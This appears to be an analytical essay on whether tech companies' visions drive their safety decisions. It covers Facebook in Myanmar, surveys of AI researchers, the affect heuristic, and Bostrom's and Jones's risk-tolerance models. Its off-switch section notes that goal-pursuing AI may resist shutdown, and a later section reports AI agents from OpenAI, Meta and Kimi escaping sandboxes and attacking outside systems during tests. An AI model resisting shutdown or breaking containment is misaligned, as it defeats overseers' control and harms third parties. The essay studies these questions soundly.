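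Bosworth disowned the memo within minutes of BuzzFeed's report. TheWrap's *Facebook VP Says He Doesn’t Agree With Own ‘Ugly’ Memo* quotes him as saying that he "didn't agree with it even when I wrote it" and had wanted to start a debate. He was less definite in a new note to staff, which Vice quoted, saying he would not "go quite as far as to call it a straw man". Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with the memo, and that "we've never believed the ends justify the means". A former employee told BuzzFeed that the memo was one of Bosworth's least popular posts.

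These replies are good evidence that most staff did not accept the memo's conclusion, but weaker evidence about whether they accepted its premise. Zuckerberg added that the company now recognised that connecting people "isn't enough by itself" and had changed its mission in 2017 to reflect this. That suggests the old mission had treated connection as nearly enough. The change was gradual. In an open letter that February, Zuckerberg (2017) still wrote of "our journey to connect the world", though he also discussed false news and people seeing only opinions like their own.

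Bosworth returned to the subject in a 2021 interview with Axios. Hendrix (2021) transcribed most of it in *Andrew Bosworth*. Asked about the attack on the US Capitol that January, Bosworth answered that nobody can bring together isolated or vulnerable people without also bringing together people with violent ideologies. "I don't think it's a solvable problem," he said. Hendrix concluded that Bosworth's thinking had hardly changed since 2016. That goes a little too far, because Bosworth also said that Facebook was making false information harder to spread, which someone who believed that all connection was good would have no reason to do.

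### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar came online very quickly. In 2009, under military rule, less than 1 per cent of its people had a smartphone or internet at home, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned. After the country opened up in 2011, shops sold phones with Facebook already installed, and for most users Facebook was the internet. Mobile operators offered it without data charges. One operator's former chief executive said that his company had done this on its own initiative and that Facebook "should be sending flowers to me". The number of Facebook users there rose from 1.2 million in 2014 to 18 million in 2018, according to figures in Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*.

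Outsiders warned the company early in this growth. Riots in June 2012 between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had killed at least 80 people, and abuse of the Rohingya had appeared on Facebook. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker, raised the problem with Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice-president for communications and public policy. He put her in touch with Internet.org, the company's project to bring the internet to developing countries, and with two officials. She said that none of these people could deal with the problem and that Facebook was more excited about the chance to connect people.

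Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, sent Facebook more examples between March and December 2014, including a page that the company removed, whose title promised to "genocide all of the Muslims". In March 2015 he spoke to more than a dozen employees at headquarters, and the entrepreneur David Madden gave another talk there two months later. "It couldn't have been presented to them more clearly," Madden told Reuters.

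Facebook had very few people who could act on such warnings. In early 2015 Reuters counted two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts. The company had about four during that year, or one for every 1.8 million users. By June 2018 a contractor had about 60 people doing this work, roughly one for every 300,000 users. The reporting system was also clumsy. Activists complained for six weeks about a post calling an aid worker a traitor before an employee explained that reviewers had rejected the complaint because the activists had reported the photograph but not the comment above it.

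In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. The mission concluded later that year that there was enough evidence to investigate and prosecute senior officers for genocide. In its written report, it was more cautious than Darusman about the role of social media. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective", but said that an independent examination was still needed of how far posts had led to violence. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for Myanmar.

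The mission had also tried Facebook's reporting system. A post had led users to call for the murder of a human rights worker accused of helping the investigators. According to The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the U.N. Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018), the mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that it broke no rule. An email to an official address went unanswered. The post came down several weeks later, after the mission found a contact inside the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards.

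BSR, a non-profit organisation that advises companies on human rights, interviewed about 60 people for its assessment of Facebook's impact in Myanmar. In Facebook's announcement of the results, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) said BSR had concluded that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. Newspapers treated this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that the assessment gives a different picture, and much of it is milder. BSR warned against overestimating Facebook's link to the abuses and judged that the company was "directly linked" to the risk of violence through its users but did not cause or contribute to it.

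That judgement is convincing about the army. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that UN investigators later examined 37 pages with no visible connection to the military and found hate speech on 30 of them. Shared creators and administrators connected the pages. The judgement is less convincing about Facebook's part, because the company's software ranked the posts that each user saw. That ranking contributed in some way, even if nobody has measured its effect.

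Facebook also did a lot of good in Myanmar. People told BSR that the platform let them criticise officials, get public services fixed and organise peaceful protests in ways that had been impossible before. "Facebook isn't the problem; the context is the problem," one of them said. Even the critics BSR quoted wanted the company to stay and enforce its rules.

Facebook improved quickly once it tried. It banned 20 military figures and organisations in August 2018 and had 99 Burmese-language reviewers by November. It found 63 per cent of the hate speech posts it acted against before anyone complained, up from 13 per cent at the end of 2017, though these figures don't count the posts it missed. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports a later test by a local group, in which Facebook deleted only half of the hate speech that broke its rules. Automatic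 detection was harder because most people in Myanmar typed in a non-standard text encoding, but the company could have hired reviewers at any time. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN mission, told Gizmodo it was as though Facebook's approach had been to "apologise after the fact".

### Would advertising explain it?

Profit would be a simpler explanation than the belief. Facebook earned nearly all its money from advertising, so more users meant more attention to sell, while Burmese-speaking reviewers cost money without bringing any in. Facebook made $15.9 billion in profit in 2017 and could easily have paid for hundreds of them, but little in Myanmar forced it to do so until the scandal threatened its reputation in richer markets. One person told BSR that the company cared more about "repairing its reputation on Capitol Hill".

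Advertising explains the expansion less well, since a company interested only in the next year's profit would not have pursued it. Caribou's *The land where Facebook loses money* pointed out that hundreds of millions of users in poorer countries cost Facebook money but brought in little revenue. Free Basics, a stripped-down free service that Facebook launched in Myanmar in mid-2016, around the time of Bosworth's memo, carried no advertisements.

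Advertising revenue could also explain the expansion if Facebook was willing to wait long enough for it. Amnesty International found that Free Basics let the company collect masses of data from people in poorer countries, and a 2019 UN report noted that more local data would help it target advertisements. Bosworth's remark about products "everyone use" suggests another commercial reason to sign up users before they are profitable, which is to keep rivals out. But with a long enough horizon, almost any loss can be explained as an investment.

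People who wanted connection to help Myanmar had a strong reason to hire someone who could read what users there were writing. Their belief in connection explains why they would overlook this only if they assumed that connection was good whatever people said. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* repeats the recollection of an employee who worked on the company's expansion and could not remember anyone directly asking Zuckerberg or his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, whether there were safeguards. This gives some support to the idea that they made that assumption, but people who cared only about growth might not have asked either.

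Staffing by country can help show whether money or a general faith in connection led Facebook to neglect moderation. If money decided, reviewers should be concentrated where users were worth most to advertisers, whereas faith in connection should have left moderation thin everywhere. Internal documents released in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, provide some evidence. One showed that 87 per cent of the time budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North America had about 10 per cent of daily users. Facebook replied that the figure left out its outside fact-checkers. The pattern suggests that money was the reason for the neglect, though American politicians were also putting the most pressure on the company.

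A case where the mission and the revenue conflicted would be better evidence. If Facebook had kept a free service running for years after deciding it would never make money, that would suggest the company believed in its mission. The most direct evidence would be a record of why managers did not hire more Burmese speakers between 2013 and 2015, and whether anyone proposed it and was refused because of the cost. Facebook's policy chief for the region, Mia Garlick, admitted that the company had been "too slow", and Warofka admitted that it had not done enough, but neither gave a reason.

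## Whether visions cause choices or only justify them

Nobody at Facebook has explained why the company hired so few Burmese speakers, so faith in connection and a wish to save money both remain possible reasons. Likewise, when an AI company takes a risk that its vision and its investors both favour, the decision alone can't show which of them mattered. The vision may have been one of the causes, or the company may have acted for money and afterwards described the risk as necessary for a better future.

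### The causal argument

The claim that visions cause safety choices depends on three premises:

1. Leaders and staff believe in the vision.
2. The company builds it into its hiring, goals and rules.
3. Some of the company's decisions would be different without it.

All three have to be true. A company's staff could sincerely believe in its vision and still release every model on the date they would have chosen for financial reasons alone.

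Public essays are weak evidence of what their writers believe, because the writers gain from them, and anonymous interviews are better. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, some of them at the leading American companies. Everyone who worked at those companies reported regular discussions there about self-improving AI. One participant praised leaders who "talk openly" about the dangers and encourage staff to think about them. Another said that even colleagues who were not "believers in AGI or something" had these discussions.

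However, the interviews were about how powerful AI might become and what could go wrong, and hardly touched on cured diseases or shared wealth. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. This supports only the weaker premise that many people in these companies believe AI will transform the world. The argument also depends on their believing that AI will improve it, and they may not be confident of that.

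The premise about goals and rules faces a different objection, that a company's real goals turn out to be financial once someone has to write them down. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, points to a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This definition suggests that much of a vision can disappear when lawyers turn it into an enforceable term. It doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI cared about anything else, because a contract needs a test that both sides can check. Hiring is a more promising place to look for a vision's influence, since people who could earn a good salary at several companies may choose between them for reasons other than pay.

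Chinese companies seem to contradict the last premise. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that these companies are "very application oriented" and just want to make money with AI. Yet they build strong models too, apparently without a utopian vision. The best reply is that Chinese developers had an easier task, because they could see from American results that very large models worked before they paid for their own. A vision may have persuaded the first researchers and investors to try, and mattered much less to those who came later.

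A vision can also shape safety choices without deciding everything. Commercial pressure might ensure that a company releases a model this year, while the vision affects how many weeks of testing come first or which warning signs the testers treat as serious. These differences matter for safety, but outsiders rarely see them.

### The case for money and rivalry

The best version of the rival view accepts that the leaders are sincere. Karpf (2026), who has spent years analyzing technology leaders' manifestos, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf also holds that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money". In his view, companies develop the uses that pay, and regulation can change which uses are profitable, but a leader's good intentions do not.

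Karpf's main evidence is the timing of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September 2026 call for slower development. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf concluded that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

A share sale adds owners who expect growth, so a leader who put safety first would have had a reason to wait, even though the sale doesn't by itself make any model more dangerous. Amodei could answer that staying among the leaders takes a great deal of money, and that only a leading company can persuade the others to slow down. That may be true, but he could use the same answer to justify almost any profitable decision, so it isn't evidence that safety comes first.

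Karpf is equally suspicious of Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work alongside its staff. Banks accept such supervisors because governments require them, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its promise. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn for similar work, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs there.

The AI Now Institute explains why chief executives might write long essays about the future of humanity even if money drives their companies' choices. The promise that AGI is near sustains investment in chips and data centres, which helps the companies that already control them. It also supports the idea that if one company doesn't build AGI another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing. And it makes present harms look acceptable. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed worries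 about AI's effects on the climate by arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. In the institute's account, the reasoning is that society should therefore build more data centres and let AGI find the solution.

Such promises can also attract public money. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI and failed to meet even its own goals. According to the institute, warnings about human extinction help the industry as promises do, because they also make AI look all-powerful. The vision can have these effects even if nobody believes it, as long as investors and job applicants find it attractive or expect that others will.

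The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also often gave commercial reasons when discussing whether a company would release an AI that could do AI research. In ten interviews, participants mentioned the need to earn revenue and satisfy investors as a reason to release it. One of them, a startup founder, said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". But in twelve interviews, participants said a company would have reason to keep the model private because releasing it would help competitors.

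The view that commercial motives drive these choices has a weakness. If those motives can explain both releasing a model and withholding it, they explain very little unless someone says in advance which choice would be more profitable. Critics make the same complaint about sociotechnical imaginaries, which can also seem to explain any outcome.

### Beliefs older than the companies

Some critics go further than Karpf and suspect that the companies warn of disaster insincerely, to make their products sound impressive or to win regulations that shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders held these fears before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, in a discussion whose transcript runs to 62 pages. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic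 existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. People with no shares to promote have similar fears. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

Owning part of Anthropic can't have given Amodei a belief that he already held eight years before the company existed. But Alexander is defending the warnings and says much less about the promises. His father's death gave Amodei a reason to want faster medical progress that has nothing to do with his shares, but the public account of that reason comes from Amodei himself, writing as a chief executive.

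A long-held belief doesn't necessarily guide new decisions. Alexander retells a story from The New Yorker about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley showed the company's executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander adds that Amodei led a safety faction and Brockman a business faction, and that Brockman usually won.

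The story depends on one participant's memory. If it is accurate, it supports Karpf's view at least as much as Alexander's, because Amodei's beliefs were sincere and he still lost most of the arguments. It also suggests that the phrase "the company's vision" can be misleading, since OpenAI's leaders disagreed about what mattered.

Investors may also have selected among beliefs. In 2013, some people wanted to build superintelligence, while others thought nobody should. Only those who wanted to build it could later offer investors a company to invest in. In that case, funding would explain why people with these beliefs run the companies, even though it never changed anyone's mind.

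Barkett replies instead that a company's vision helps determine its interests. His argument that leaders create a role for themselves as stewards of the future is abstract, but Anthropic's $30 trillion market illustrates it. Revenue on that scale is plausible only if AI does a large part of the world's paid work. Investors who buy shares for that reason accept a vision of the future as well as wanting money. The vision also affects what counts as a loss. A company that expects superintelligence within a few years will regard a six-month delay as a disaster, while one that expects slow progress might hardly notice it.

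Barkett thinks the difference matters to regulators. If the essays were only a communication strategy, disclosure rules might be enough. If they help create the companies' authority over the technology, outsiders need some way to challenge that authority. But he gives no example of a company whose interests changed after its leaders adopted a vision. His reply shows why money and vision are hard to separate, but not how much each contributes.

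### Who joins and who leaves

A vision could affect a company's choices without changing anyone's mind, by influencing who works there. If people who expect AGI soon apply to AI companies and sceptics stay at universities, the companies will fill up with believers, who then run the tests and judge the results.

The interview study by Field and colleagues contains some evidence of this. Participants from leading AI companies mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join these companies. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations. The interviewers found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts.

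This is weak evidence for a large claim. Field and colleagues make the point in one sentence and don't say how many participants raised it or what the believers believe in. The sample was small and not random, and one researcher identified the themes in the transcripts.

The study describes a gap that selection could help explain. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles. The academics also described a culture that discourages belief. One said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

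But people might also become believers after they join. One participant attributed the gap to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" inside the companies, where staff had watched one sceptical prediction after another fail. That would be learning from evidence, and the speed of progress since the interviews makes this explanation more credible. Sceptical participants said companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers. Selection, learning and incentives would all produce the same gap, and a single round of interviews can't distinguish between them.

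It is also unclear which way selection would push safety choices. A researcher who believes deeply in superintelligence may be terrified of it, and a company whose researchers share that fear might test its models more thoroughly than a company of sceptics would.

Departures could weaken the case for caution inside AI companies. Alexander lists several people who left because of the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". These cases show, as Alexander argues, that the fear is sincere. But when the people most willing to slow a company down leave, they can no longer argue for it from inside, and the remaining staff are, on average, slightly more comfortable with the risk.

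### How a promised benefit can make danger look smaller

A vision might also change how dangerous a technology seems to the people building it. Psychologists have studied a mental shortcut that could have this effect, called the affect heuristic. People may judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall good or bad feeling about it (their "affect"), instead of estimating each separately. Someone who likes nuclear power would then rate its benefits high and its risks low.

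Risk and benefit probably tend to rise together in the real world, because society has little reason to allow activities that are both dangerous and useless. But people tend to judge riskier activities to be less beneficial. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found this pattern with two different measures and linked it to how favourably a person viewed the activity or technology overall. Their study couldn't establish that this feeling came before those judgements. People might instead have weighed the pros and cons, then given the net result whether they were asked about risk or benefit.

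Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments on whether feelings shape how people judge risks and benefits. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel. Half of them had to answer each question within about five seconds, which left little time for analysis. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that the students who saw more benefit saw less risk. The average was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, as one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they are short of time. When the researchers looked at each student's own ratings across the items, the difference was smaller and could more easily have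 been chance.

In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each, covering only its risks or only its benefits, and rated it again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though they had read nothing about benefits.

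The results varied a lot around these averages. The texts changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 per cent of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

The overall effect nevertheless held up in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), in which Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They used the original texts and published their analysis plans beforehand.

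| What people read | Rating that the text left out | Average change, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| The risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

The most relevant result here is that reading one paragraph about a technology's high benefits made it seem a little safer. The paragraph on nuclear power promised energy "in an almost unlimited amount" and a contribution to national prosperity, much as the AI leaders' essays promise abundance. Reading that the benefits were low did not make the technologies seem more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause the effect. Some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

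All of these participants were ordinary people or students, and most presumably knew little about nuclear engineering, whereas AI developers can draw on test results. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, provide a partial check by comparing how 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts rated short scenarios about the future of AI. People who saw more benefit again saw less risk, but the correlation was weaker among the experts (−0.30) than among the public (−0.64), so expertise may help people judge risk and benefit separately.

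The experts may have been biased in a different way. Brauner and colleagues calculated how strongly each person's view of the risks and benefits predicted their overall judgement of AI. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. The experts' view of the benefits affected their view of the risks less than the public's did, but the experts gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. These results are not direct evidence about company staff, because the experts were academics, most of them in Germany, and some had only basic knowledge of AI.

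The pattern also appears outside Germany. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.50 among 60 people in China. However, *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, cites a growing number of findings that many people see AI as both very beneficial and very risky.

Leaders of AI companies often describe AI as both highly beneficial and dangerous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to defeat most diseases but also thinks it could cause a catastrophe, whereas the affect heuristic predicts that someone so hopeful would judge the risk to be low. If the heuristic matters inside Anthropic, it is more likely to affect smaller judgements that staff often have to make quickly, such as whether an odd test result justifies postponing a release. Rivalry could then strengthen the vision's influence, because competition leaves less time for analysis and people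 in a hurry seem to rely more on their feelings. But a release schedule measured in weeks is very different from a five-second limit in an experiment, and nobody appears to have tested the idea on people who approve AI models.

### Wanting AGI and trusting the off switch

An AI that is pursuing a goal may resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, who later led the interview study, asked AI experts how far they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". He also asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement, agreement with the statement averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those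 who wanted nobody ever to build it.

We would expect this if hope for AGI made people complacent. But the belief about safety could equally come first, since someone who has concluded that an off switch will work has less reason to delay AGI. That would be a sensible response to an engineering belief, even a mistaken one.

Something other than a vision could also explain both how soon people want AI and whether they trust the off switch. Field found that people who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to want it sooner, to trust the off switch and to know less about safety research. Reading that research might make someone doubt the off switch and want to wait. Or people who already worry may be more likely to read it.

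The sample also limits what the survey can show. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents who worked in industry trusted the off switch slightly less than academics did (2.71 against 2.93), which counts against the idea that building AI makes people complacent about controlling it. But they were also more likely than academics to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only about one respondent in six worked in industry, so both differences are weak evidence. The survey didn't ask why people wanted AGI, and someone could want it soon for the money rather than because of a utopian vision.

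### Did the goal of superintelligence excuse careless testing?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written in September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build powerful AI "tend to care less about the damage" they do on the way. His example was OpenAI, whose agents attacked outside computer systems during testing that summer. He accused the company of removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly out of desperation to do well on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone towards superintelligence.

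Newport admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score to impress investors before a share sale. He says conversations with "sources connected to these companies" persuaded him that futurist ideas drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He doesn't name the sources, quote them or say how many there were. They may well have inside knowledge, but readers can't check whether they took part in the decision about the tests or only know the general mood at the companies.

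Newport's wording also leaves open whether the vision caused the tests or only justified them. He writes that the people responsible "likely justified" the tests by their grander goal, which could be true even if they ran the tests to please investors. The belief he describes also makes winning a race the condition for a good future, so if he is right about what these people think, they wouldn't separate the vision from the competition either.

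A reader who commented on Newport's essay made a better objection: AI agents from Meta and from the Chinese Kimi K3 model had also escaped from sandboxes, so strange beliefs at OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. If companies with very different visions make similar mistakes, haste or the difficulty of containing capable agents may explain more than any vision. Newport's claim is plausible as a description of how some staff justified to themselves the risk OpenAI took, but it needs documents or named witnesses to establish why OpenAI took it.

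### What would separate the two views

Cases where a company's vision conflicts with its financial interest are the most useful. Suppose a company's lawyers and largest customers asked for three more months of testing, but its leaders released the model anyway because they thought delay would cost lives. That would be strong evidence that a vision had raised the company's risk tolerance, because waiting would have been more profitable. If a company instead dropped its hopes for medicine or fair distribution whenever they became expensive, the vision would look like a justification.

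Changes of ownership or leadership could also help show whether visions cause choices. A company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in September 2026, gains new owners but can keep the same chief executive, with the same published beliefs. If its safety rules weaken over the next few years as shareholders press for growth, that would support the view that money drives its choices, provided that rivals and regulators haven't changed much. A company that kept its investors but appointed a leader with a very different vision would provide the reverse test. If its decisions stayed the same, that would suggest the old vision had made little difference.

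Internal records could show when people brought up the benefits. If minutes and messages show staff citing future cures while they were still deciding whether to release a model, the vision was at least part of the decision. If the cures first appear in the draft of the announcement, it probably wasn't. Records made at the time would be much better evidence than recollections like Hedley's, although people can rationalise in a meeting too.

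To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to question the same people more than once. They could ask scientists about the off switch before they join an AI company and again a year later, and put the same questions to people who turned down a job there. Differences between the two groups before anyone starts work would point to selection, while later changes would point to experience or incentives.

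An AI company could also run a version of the Oregon experiment on its own staff. It would randomly split safety reviewers into two groups, have one read a page about diseases the model might help cure and the other read something neutral, and then give both groups the same test results. If the reviewers who read about cures rated the model as less dangerous, money could not explain the difference, because both groups would have the same employer, pay and rivals.

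## How much risk a promised benefit can justify

A safety reviewer who has just read about future cures may underestimate how dangerous a model is. Or she may judge the danger correctly and approve the model anyway because she thinks the cures are worth the risk. In that second case, the promise has raised her risk tolerance, the largest probability of serious harm she will accept. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how high that tolerance could reasonably be when the promised benefit is a utopia.

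Leaders of AI companies talk openly about risks that most other industries would refuse to take. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of AI reaching roughly human level at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". By comparison, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

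Estimating the danger, as Amodei and Legg did, does not imply accepting it. A leader who expects rivals to build superintelligence regardless may believe that his own company adds little to the risk, or even lowers it. The calculation is simpler for humanity as a whole, because if everyone stopped, nobody would build superintelligence.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky heart surgery than playing Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day that the world goes without superintelligence.

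Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. He then assumes a successful superintelligence would end ageing, so everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of them die each year. At that constant rate, the average remaining life is 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

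Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, and never launching it gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

If success would give people only 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or one third.

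Bostrom's general formula also allows for a better life as well as a longer one. He writes *m*₀ for the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quality of life before and after. Launching now beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case doubles from one third to two thirds. In the 1,400-year case it rises only from 97 to about 99 per cent, because it was already close to 100.

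These limits treat 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Few people value their lives that way, and Bostrom concedes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He allows for this with a fairly mild adjustment from health economics, which would lower the limit in the simple choice above from 97 per cent to about 93. A reader who finds 97 per cent absurd will probably object to 93 almost as much, so the objection must be to something other than how the extra years are valued.

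One problem is that the limit applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. A dying patient may accept terrible odds if surgery today is his only chance, but he would be foolish to accept them if he could wait a month for a much better surgeon.

A limit of this kind also applies to the whole project of building superintelligence, so companies cannot apply the full limit anew to each product. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes this point in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* about the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. If companies accepted a 2 per cent risk with each new model, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

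### More money or more years

The AI leaders promise wealth as well as health, and the two justify very different amounts of risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why with the standard idea that extra money matters less to people the more they already have. Economists call this the curvature of utility, where utility measures how good someone's life is, and express it as a number called risk aversion.

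With a risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to it, so it can grow without limit. With a risk aversion of 2 or more, the gains shrink so quickly that utility never rises above a ceiling, however much people consume.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. To decide when to stop, society has to compare the growth with the value of the lives at stake. Americans' choices about safety and pay imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000. They consume about $40,000 a year, so the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption is about six. Another year of AI is worth the danger as long as this ratio is below ten, because the 10 per cent growth is then greater than the 1 per cent risk multiplied by the ratio.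 The ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. That takes 40 years, and society should accept the roughly one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With a risk aversion of 2, the ratio reaches ten once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

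Jones says he made up the 1 per cent, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the danger is 2 per cent a year, the ratio at which society should stop is five. Americans are already at six, so they should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

His second model has a single, immediate risk and lets AI lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking for each kind of success.

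| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2 and Jones's other numbers, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent because it would add little to utility. If an American's life today has a utility of 6, unlimited consumption would raise it to 7, which could justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Ordinary economic growth would deliver half of that gain without AI, after discounting for the wait, so the limit is half of 1 in 7.

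Longer lives change the result because this ceiling does not apply to them. Extinction and disease are both ways of dying, so a person can weigh one against the other directly, without first converting money into well-being. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction. The figure would be 50 per cent if Jones did not discount the future by 1 per cent a year, which makes later years count for less.

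Some of Jones's results depend heavily on that discount rate. If people care more about the future and AI brings only wealth, the limit falls towards zero, because they would be risking an almost endless future. If AI also lengthens lives, the limit can rise above 90 per cent, but Jones gets that figure by choosing a rate that hardly discounts the future with AI. In a simpler example with a stable population and no discounting, he finds a limit of 50 per cent for doubling people's lifespans.

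Amodei's hope of doubling the human lifespan is therefore a much stronger reason for taking risks than Altman's "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy. On Jones's preferred assumptions, with a risk aversion of 2 or more, only the medical part of the leaders' visions could justify risks close to those they describe. Even that part could not justify the upper half of Legg's range.

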